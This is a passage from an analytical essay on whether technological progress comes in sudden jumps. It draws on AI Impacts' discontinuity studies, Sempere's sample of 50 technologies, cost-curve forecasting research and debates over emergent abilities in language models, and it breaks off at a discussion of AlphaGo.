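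The Atlantic crossing allows a comparison within a single metric. Progress was smooth before 1909, while shipping companies were competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. AI Impacts found four more jumps of 19 to 25 years between 1938 and 1974, after aircraft had taken over. By then people seem to have been less interested in setting records. A crossing in 1979 set the record for subsonic airliners in an aircraft built in 1965, so somebody could probably have set it years earlier. AI Impacts calls this weak support for the idea that jumps are associated with neglected metrics. The change from ships to aircraft is an obvious alternative explanation.

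### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere wanted to estimate how often jumps occur from a sample that wasn't selected for them. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, which includes ceramics, condoms and spaceflight. The editors who wrote those histories were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. They may have favoured famous technologies or those of the English-speaking world, but Sempere thought the list was close enough to random for a first estimate.

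He then read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever had a discontinuity and, if so, how big. Because he did not require a metric or a data series, he could include technologies that AI Impacts would have had to drop for lack of data, but nobody can check his answers by calculation. He suspected that his interest in the subject had led him to see too many jumps, and suggested pooling several people's judgements.

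He judged that 19 of the technologies plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He classed 12, or 24% of the sample, as big: aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. He then assumed that closer investigation would find a third of these to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which leaves four technologies, or 8% of the sample.

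The range of 8% to 24% therefore reflects two standards for a big jump, and the link between them is a guess. It also leaves out sampling error. With a truly random sample of 50, a count of 12 would be compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%, and a count of four with about 3% to 19%.

One reader objected that, with enough archives and hindsight, somebody can nearly always find a variable that rose continuously. He thought it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. European ships, for example, may have improved gradually, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not been looking for smooth trends, and that if he had, 12 out of 50 would be a lower bound.

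### The replies from AI Impacts and Shah

A member of the AI Impacts team thought the 8% was reasonable but possibly too high. He described his group's work as four successive filters. People suggest some technologies as candidates, a little research shows which of these are promising, data confirm a jump in some of the promising ones, and a few of those jumps are large and robust. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that passed the last two filters. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would pass the first two.

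On this reading, the two figures should be multiplied. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He had classed seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. Three sevenths of 24% is about 10%, which is close to Sempere's guess. He noted that eight cases are very few, and that three successes would be about as likely as two if the true rate were 32%.

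The AI Impacts researcher's other concern was the breadth of the categories. Robotics contains many technologies, while condoms are nearly a single product. Even if jumps were very rare, most broad fields might contain one, so counting fields exaggerates how often any particular technology jumps. Sempere later sorted the technologies in his data by breadth. Big jumps appeared in 24% of both broad and narrow fields, but medium ones appeared in 29% of broad fields and 10% of narrow ones. He had judged breadth partly by intuition, and each group contained fewer than 30 technologies.

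Sempere also brought his figures to the discussion between Bensinger and Shah, where he thought the 5% that kept coming up was much too low. Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field would have a big discontinuity at some point in its history. He then went through the 12 big cases, warning that he knew little about most of them, and disputed about half. Petroleum use had grown suddenly, but he expected that whenever a better technology replaces a worse one. He wanted to know whether people's ability to heat their homes had jumped. Radar had improved quickly because governments had spent heavily on it, as a gradualist would expect. Nobody had tried hard to speed up car production before Ford, so a jump there did not surprise him.

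Shah sympathized with the critics only on radio, where AI Impacts had fitted a curve that made progress look smooth. He said he would not have chosen that kind of curve before seeing the data. He agreed that nuclear weapons and spaceflight were real discontinuities, thought printing and rockets probably were too, and leaned towards counting aluminium. Those five cases make up 10% of the sample.

One of Sempere's less certain cases was the transistor, specifically the MOSFET, a 1959 design that made it possible to put very large numbers of transistors on a chip. Shah replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that the gains came from decades of further work. Another commenter pointed to Nordhaus's data on computing, in which the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate around 1959. Sempere argued that the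 MOSFET was much better for miniaturization, even if it was worse in its first years. They could both be right, since calculations per dollar is a value proxy and miniaturization is a feature. But the gain in miniaturization also took decades to arrive, so it was not a single step.

Sempere counted printing as a big jump and was surprised that AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices as large and robust. AI Impacts had measured a jump of about 180 years in the number of books produced per century. But most of its data points were a hundred years apart, and the same series had jumps of more than a century in 900, 1200 and 1550. It also had evidence that book prices had fallen about as much earlier, when paper replaced parchment. It was more convinced by a change in the growth rate, with the doubling time for book production falling from 104 years to 43. Shah accepted printing as a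 jump and thought he could explain it, since scribes were producing perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year and presumably very few people were trying to improve the process.

Sempere had a different explanation, that Europeans had applied a Chinese technique to an alphabet that suited it far better. Another reader thought this extremely unlikely, since Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact and Gutenberg's method of casting type had no Chinese precedent. Sempere marked his explanation as probably wrong. His coding doesn't depend on the explanation, but the episode shows how little research went into each entry in a list of 50.

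### Why "ever" and "per year" give such different numbers

Most of the figures above answer one of two questions. Sempere's 24% is the chance that a field has had a big jump at any time in its history. AI Impacts' average of 0.1% is the chance that one metric has a large, robust jump in one year. If the chance of a jump is p each year and the years are independent, then

chance of at least one jump in n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

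| Chance per year | Over 25 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 99% |

A 24% chance of a big jump over a field's 200-year history works out to about 0.14% in any one year, or about 3.4% over the next 25 years. Estimates of 24% and 3% may therefore reflect the same belief about the field over different periods.

Sempere made his own estimate of the yearly chance of a big jump, based on how long each technology took to have its first one. Measured from the first mention of the technology, the average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. But fields such as aviation have extremely long histories if the first dreams of flight are counted. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or later for newer technologies, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year. A yearly chance of 1% gives a 22% chance over 25 years,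 which is high enough for planners to worry about.

But Sempere's averages leave out every technology that has not yet had a big jump, so the 1% applies only to those that eventually have one, and nobody knows in advance which those are. If the 38 technologies without a big jump had each gone 150 years without one, the sample would contain 11 jumps in about 6,700 years of waiting, which is 0.16% a year and 4% over 25 years. Sempere allowed for this by multiplying his 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology will ever have a big jump, which brought him back to 0.1% a year.

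The average from AI Impacts also depends on how it counted the years. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates. Pooling the years from all its metrics, it reports a rate of only about 0.02% a year, but warns that this figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data. Neither number is a good guide to the present, since most of the jumps it found came after 1800. That could be because progress was faster or because the records are better.

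The chance of seeing a jump depends on the number of metrics as much as on the number of years. If a technology had ten independent metrics, each with a 0.1% chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump within 25 years would be 22%. Real metrics tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a critic who watches all ten has a fair chance of seeing a jump, even though a gradualist who names one metric in advance can reasonably expect it to stay smooth.

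Shah went below 24% for AI mainly because the argument there concerns a jump at a particular moment, just as AI reaches roughly human-level ability. He saw no conflict between a 24% chance of a jump somewhere in a field's history and a 5% chance of one at that moment. Sempere went higher, putting the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30%, and at 2% a year if it was going to happen at all, but he said that he had not reached these numbers in a principled way.

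## What do large collections of cost and performance data show?

AI Impacts searched for jumps, and Sempere relied on his own reading. Other researchers have gathered yearly figures on as many products as they could find and tested whether simple formulas could predict them. The largest of these collections record costs, which the formulas predicted fairly well. But collections that track the best product on sale show long plateaus and sudden steps.

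### Two formulas for falling costs

The name "Moore's law" has referred to several different quantities, but in this literature it usually means a general claim, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(−rt)

The rate r can differ from one technology to the next. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on experience instead of time. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual form:

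Y = aX^b

Here X is the number of units produced so far, Y is the average cost of a unit, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^b, called the learning rate.

Suppose a lamp costs $100 and b is −0.322, which gives a learning rate of 20%. If the total number of lamps ever made doubles every three years, it will double ten times in 30 years, and the cost will fall to $100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $10.70. That is a steady fall of 7.2% a year, so Moore's law would fit the same data perfectly. The two laws' predictions differ only if the total's growth rate changes. If the total begins doubling every six years instead, the cost will fall by 3.7% a year under Wright's law but still by 7.2% under Moore's law.

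### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They took the data from research articles, government reports and market research. They included every available series in which the unit kept the same function, both the price or cost of a unit and the amount produced were recorded, and the data covered at least ten years with none missing.

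They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, fitting each formula only to data from before it, and forecasting the years that followed. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. Output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and when it does, the two laws make the same predictions, as in the lamp example. This seems to be why their results were close. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly better and that the two laws usually missed in the same direction.

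A formula by Nordhaus that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. For the other formulas, errors grew with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

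### A trend that wanders

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used much of the same data to ask how large the errors of a simple forecast should be. Most earlier work had drawn a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treated departures from it as temporary. They used a random walk with drift instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this model, y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if costs are falling) and n is that year's surprise, which has a standard deviation of K. Surprises have permanent effects. If a cost suddenly drops 30% below its trend, the random walk continues from the new level at the same average rate, whereas a forecast based on a fixed trend line would have the cost drift back to the line.

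To make a forecast, they took the average change over the previous m years and extended it from the latest figure. If the model is right, the typical error after τ years is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

leaving aside a correction for having to estimate K from a few points. The first term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty.

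Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead in this way, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. They could match the real errors by assuming that about 63% of one year's surprise carries over into the next, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes the opposite bias in a test on six energy technologies, where both experts and formulas predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

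These results support the gradualist on one important point, that past rates of progress contain a good deal of information about future ones. But the trends are predictable only within wide limits. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated that prices fell by about 10% a year on average, with typical yearly deviations from that trend of about 15%, larger than the average fall itself. Using those figures, their method gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

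The same data suggest that jumps in cost are rare. Across the technologies, K, the size of a typical yearly surprise, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves 10% a year would therefore have typical surprises of a little under 10%, or about one year of progress. A jump of ten years' progress would be more than ten times the typical surprise, which would practically never happen if surprises follow a bell curve. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme surprises were more common than a bell curve implies.

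However, the collection is too small to measure how often the largest jumps occur. The tested series contain about 950 year-to-year changes. AI Impacts estimated that a metric has a large, robust jump in 0.02% to 0.1% of years. At those rates, 950 years of data would contain less than one such jump on average. The forecasts are also concentrated in a few long series. One fifth of them are for the cost of American milk, which has 79 years of data, although the results were similar when each technology had equal weight.

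### Which series they dropped

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, because they were interested in technologies that improve. The 13 were nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, gas-fired power, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol, corn, cane sugar, gas ranges and four chemicals. Of the 53 they tested, 39 were chemicals or metals, many of them from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group.

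This filter makes the collection useless for estimating what share of technologies get cheaper, and it also favors smooth series. A significance test divides the average improvement by the noise, so a technology can fail because it improved unevenly. Milk and corn both got about 2% cheaper a year, but the standard deviation of the yearly changes was 2% for milk and 17% for corn, and only milk passed. Corn had a shorter series, but with that much noise it would probably have failed even with 79 years of data.

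The filter also made it easier for trend forecasts to beat a forecast of no change. In the random walk model, extending the average of the last m yearly changes beats predicting no change only when the true yearly improvement is larger than K/√m, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With five past changes, the threshold for solar panels was about 7%, and their improvement was 10%. For corn, the threshold was about 8% and the improvement was 2%, so a forecaster would have done better to predict no change. The significance test removes cases like corn.

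Farmer and Lafond ran the test on each complete series, so a technology that improved for ten years and then stalled for twenty could fail because of the stall, even though a forecaster in year ten would have expected more progress. Their results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but random removal can't reveal a bias in how the 53 were chosen.

It is hard to say how much difference this made, because a flat series can be easy to predict. Cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond dropped, was among the technologies that Nagy and colleagues had forecast best. The price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, so a forecast of little change would have done well. Testing all 66 technologies against a forecast of no change would be a simple way to find out.

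### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most awkward of the series that Farmer and Lafond removed. Commercial nuclear plants and practical solar cells both date from the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants varied widely but generally rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

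A rising cost makes the learning rate negative. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, cite nuclear reactors as evidence that learning effects are not universal, although they note that South Korea may have reduced its costs by learning locally. They explain that learning tends to be global for mass-produced goods, such as battery packs, and local for site-specific work, such as construction and permits, a distinction that fits the contrast between solar panels and reactors.

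Nuclear power is stronger evidence against the claim that technologies get cheaper than against the claim that they change smoothly. Its costs rose, but a steady rise counts as smooth here, and a forecaster who extended the early rise would have been closer than the experts. Still, the rise was not very steady. Yearly changes in cost had a standard deviation of 22%, compared with 15% for solar panels and less than 10% for most of the chemicals.

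### Technologies that leave no series

Nuclear power has a cost record because companies kept building reactors as they became more expensive. Most products that fail to improve don't last long enough to leave one. This produces survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

Suppose companies launch 100 technologies, and half become steadily cheaper. If 40 of those 50 and five of the other 50 stay on sale for ten years, a database that requires ten years of data will contain 45 technologies. Of these, 40, or 89%, will have steadily falling costs, compared with 50% of all the technologies launched.

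Survivorship makes progress look smoother only if erratic technologies disappear more often than steady ones. That seems likely, since a company can plan around a cost that falls 5% every year more easily than around one that might halve or double, but nobody has the data to show it. Hindcasting cannot detect the problem because it tests forecasts against later figures, and a product that leaves the market in year 12 has no figure for year 15. Some series end for other reasons, however. The chemical series stop in the early 1970s because of the date of the book, although people went on making polystyrene.

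Jumps can also occur between series. Nagy and colleagues required each unit to keep the same function, so a very different replacement would usually start a new series. The database would then miss the gain from switching, as official price indexes did for lighting.

Forecasters can reasonably use a database of products that lasted ten years to predict the cost of a product that has been on sale for that long. The same database is much weaker evidence about an invention that nobody has sold yet.

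### What counts as one technology

Wright's law predicts cost from the number of units produced, which depends on what an analyst counts as the same technology. Atouife and Jenkins show this for electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types have different materials and supply chains, and Chinese and Western companies make both. An analyst can assume that costs fall with the total production of all electrolyzers, of each type, or of each type within each region. Atouife and Jenkins find that these assumptions, all plausible, lead to widely different cost forecasts.

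Suppose companies have built 16 units of capacity, including one of a new type, and then add 15 more of the new type. If the new type is counted alone, its capacity has grown from 1 unit to 16, which is four doublings, and a learning rate of 20% implies a 59% fall in cost. If all types are counted together, capacity has grown from 16 units to 31, which is slightly less than one doubling, and the same learning rate implies a 19% fall. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which types to count together, as with Christiano's crowded fields.

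The parts of a technology's cost can also follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. They separated the cost of the panel or turbine from all other costs of getting a project to produce power, including installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs have not fallen.

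As turbines become cheaper, the part of the cost that doesn't fall makes up more of the total. If the two parts start out equal, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only about 1.1% a year after 25 years. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power falls to about $8 by 2050. Each part of wind's cost follows its own trend, but a straight line through the total would be too optimistic. This kind of failure gives little support to either side, because the total departs from its trend without any jump.

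### Plateaus and steps

Marketing researchers who studied performance instead of cost came to a very different conclusion. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) examined 14 technologies in four markets. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), the study found something more like steps separated by periods of little improvement than the single S-shaped curve many people expected each technology to follow.

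In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model separately estimates how long a technology will stay at its present level and how large the next improvement will be. They applied it to 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the quality buyers cared about most, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

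| Technology | Average wait | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years | 12% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.0 years | 31% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 years | 3.6 times |
| LED lamps | 3.6 years | 40% |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 years | 65% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.25 years | 42% |

They then hid the last five years of each series and tried to predict them. The median error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.20 for Step And Wait and 0.45 for an exponential curve. Predicting no change gave 0.24, so most of the advantage over the exponential came from expecting the level to stay the same. When they gave the models extra information, such as the number of competing technologies, the errors fell to 0.13 and 0.30, but the two models tied on the other measure they used, which divides each error by the level of performance.

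Sood and colleagues also say that Moore's law does not generalize across markets. They mean partly that few technologies double every 18 months, which nobody in the cost literature disputes. Their forecasting results are a more serious challenge, because the exponential curve did badly even with a different rate for each technology.

They also found that in markets with more competing technologies, steps were smaller but waits were longer. Christiano's argument that crowded fields progress smoothly predicts the smaller steps but not the longer waits. However, the number of competing technologies is only a rough guide to how many people are working on a problem.

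M'Hamdi and Jeong found even more concentrated progress in about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They studied 29 specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each one, they found the value that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and tracked the record high for that value. They counted an advance whenever the record rose by more than about 26%. Nearly 78% of the spells of advance lasted a single year. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement on average, compared with 33% if progress were perfectly steady.

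### How much of the conflict is real?

The two groups measured different things.

| | Cost collections | Step And Wait | Component records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Price or cost of one unit | One engineering quality | One technical specification |
| Unit studied | One product across an industry | One technology within a market | One specification of one type of component |
| Yearly figure | Industry-wide, often an average | Best product on sale | Highest level reached so far by the best 1% |
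| Length of series | 10–39 years in the first collection | 32 years on average | At least 8 usable years |

Whether a metric tracks the average product or the best one probably matters most. Suppose a company launches a model that is 40% better than the last one, and a quarter of buyers switch to it each year. The best product improves by 40% in one year and then not at all for three, while the average product in use improves by 8% to 10% in each of the four years. M'Hamdi and Jeong provide some evidence that the gap between the best and the average is large, since only about 1.5% of the product records were near the frontier for the typical specification.

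Measurement error can also create steps in a running record, because the record can never go down. For example, a specification might improve by 10% a year, from 100 to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161, but have its second figure recorded 40% too high, at 154. The record would then go from 100 to 154, stay there for three years, and rise to 161. M'Hamdi and Jeong accepted years with as few as 40 products, where the best 1% is less than one product, so a single odd listing could have a large effect. And because their three-year periods had to begin with a large gain, the first year was bound to look important. The true concentration is probably lower than 79%, though these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

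Sood and colleagues also used a method that assumes progress comes in steps. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step and assumed that nothing improved between steps. They acknowledge that a series of small, frequent steps, as in inkjet printers, is close to a smooth curve.

How smooth progress looks also depends on what is tracked. None of the three collections follows the best product across a whole market, which would improve more often than any single technology in it. The five kinds of monitor that Sood and colleagues studied had average waits of between 3.3 and 5.1 years. With all five on sale, one of them would improve about every ten months, although not every improvement would set a record for the market. Time resolution explains less, since all three collections use yearly figures. But many of the cost figures are yearly averages, which smooths them slightly. A series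 of 10 or 15 years is also too short to show a pattern of 20-year waits.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "sudden". Progress can consist almost entirely of steps and still contain very few discontinuities as AI Impacts measures them. The average step is worth as many years of progress as the average wait between steps, which is 3.6 years for LEDs. In 21 of the 25 technologies the average wait was less than ten years, so the average step would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. Even a step after a longer wait may not count, because AI Impacts subtracts the years since the last record.

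The four exceptions are optical storage and three kinds of lamp, and their progress is hard to call smooth on the timescale that matters to a company planning its next product. A maker of optical drives who extended an exponential trend for five years would usually have expected a large improvement and seen none. Buyers may still have seen steady progress over those years if drives were getting cheaper, but Sood and colleagues had no cost data, and M'Hamdi and Jeong lacked the prices and quantities needed to check. Settling how much of the conflict comes from the metric would require both price and performance data for the same products over the same years.

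## Do sudden gains in AI depend on how ability is scored?

Researchers studying old cost and performance records usually have to accept the metric chosen at the time. With AI programs, they can score the same saved answers again under a different rule. If a sudden gain disappears when only the scoring rule changes, the original rule caused it.

### All-or-nothing marks

Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and a program gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

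| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to the whole-answer score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. The curve is smooth, but it can easily look like it has a sudden jump. A program with a true score of 0.1% will score zero on about nine in ten 100-question tests, so early gains don't register. If companies train models of only a few sizes, each much larger than the last, one might score 3% and the next 60%.

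The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster, so that a program tends to make either no mistakes or many, whole-answer accuracy is higher than p¹⁰ and rises more gradually.

Multiple-choice tests involve a different kind of threshold, because a model gets the mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case with an underlying score that rises smoothly with a model's scale, for example in proportion to its logarithm, and a test that records success only when the score passes a set level. The mark on a single question then goes from 0 to 1 at one particular scale, but when a test's questions vary in difficulty, models pass them at different scales and the average mark rises gradually. Thresholds of this kind therefore produce a sharp jump in the average only if most of the questions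 are about equally hard.

### Emergent abilities

Language models are programs that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On their graphs, performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

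One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The gap in training computation between the two groups is at least thirtyfold, so the change may have been less abrupt than the graphs suggest.

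A third example shows how flat scores can mislead. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without a major design change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might explain the sudden gains. On six tasks, they found that larger models gave more probability to the right answers even while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get partly right.

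Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the metric had produced many of these jumps. They began with a simple model in which the chance of getting one token right depends on the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α below zero

An answer of L tokens is then entirely right with probability p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). If N is on a logarithmic axis, the formula gives the curve for p^L the same shape for a five-token answer as for one token, so a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper.

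They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. For answers of four or five digits, the share of perfect answers rose sharply with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this metric, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, the researchers also found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

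For LaMDA, they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones. The jumps disappeared again. Over 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade and exact match. That figure would be more persuasive if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules, since most jumps will appear under a very common rule whatever causes them.

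Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Here people are picking out jumps instead of smooth lines, which is the selection objection in reverse. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. Some of them would probably show a jump by chance.

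### What the smoother scores leave out

Edit distance can show whether a model is improving, but it is a poor measure of what an answer is worth to someone who wants the right total. If the correct sum is 6,000, then 7,000 scores better on edit distance than 5,999, because it has one wrong digit instead of four, even though 5,999 is much closer. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they do not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

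All-or-nothing scoring can also exaggerate how sudden a change is for users. A user who can easily check answers can ask again after a wrong one. If each independent attempt has a 35% chance of success, three attempts give a 73% chance of at least one right answer. A user who cannot check the answers cannot tell which attempt is right, and may find a program useless when it is right 60% of the time but valuable at 99%.

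The Brier score has a weakness too, because a model can improve it just by becoming less confident. On a four-option question, where lower scores are better, a model that knows nothing averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in a random option, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may therefore have come from better-judged confidence instead of more knowledge.

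### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. One reason for the disagreement is that model size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Wei and colleagues had found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not.

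Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and ran 12 tests on copies saved throughout training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, the models improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, one set of mathematical word problems in English and one in Chinese), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

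Du and colleagues still found a threshold on both exams when they used the probability of the correct option instead of right-or-wrong marks. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they point out that this does not always mean a model has got better at the task. Performance rose gradually past the threshold, so in the terms used for older technologies, this is a change in the rate of progress, not a discontinuity. It would still surprise a forecaster who had extended the flat line.

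*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall (2025)* describes a similar result in much simpler models. The larger ones acquired an ability after fewer training examples, but models of most sizes acquired it at about the same loss.

Chance can also turn a gradual change into a jump. A number called a seed determines the random settings from which a model's training starts. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, models of the same size fall into two groups depending on their seeds, one that succeeds and one that fails. Suppose failures score 10% and successes 90%, and the share of successes rises from 20% to 80% as models grow. The average then rises from 26% to 74%, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size is likely to see a jump from 10% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues report that the pattern remains under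 continuous loss metrics.

Within a single training run, ability can rise abruptly even when the score has no threshold. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small, open Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a number sequence that had started to repeat. The probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied with the seed, but larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

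Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention patterns, which control what earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied the new patterns from 16 places in the later model into the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the later one's ability. This is much stronger evidence of a real internal change than a sharp bend in a graph. However, most of their tests used a single prompt, and the timing varied slightly between prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise somewhat less sharply.

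When a language model learns grammar, jumps in individual skills can disappear in an average. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between the log probabilities a model gives to a correct sentence and to an ungrammatical version of it. For most kinds of grammar, this gap grew during the same part of training in which accuracy improved. Different kinds improved at different times, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. Overall loss helps predict a model's average performance, but it can't show when the model will learn a particular rule, much as GDP can't show when a particular invention arrived.

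*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models shift back and forth between different ways of answering certain questions during training. The shifts remain when the researchers use continuous probabilities, although scores on ten common sets of questions are stable. So Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a scoring rule can create a jump, but a smoother rule does not remove every jump.

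### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how far ahead of the trend this was, partly because they used different measures. Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead. Christiano put the jump at only a few years and credited it to the arrival of a large laboratory.

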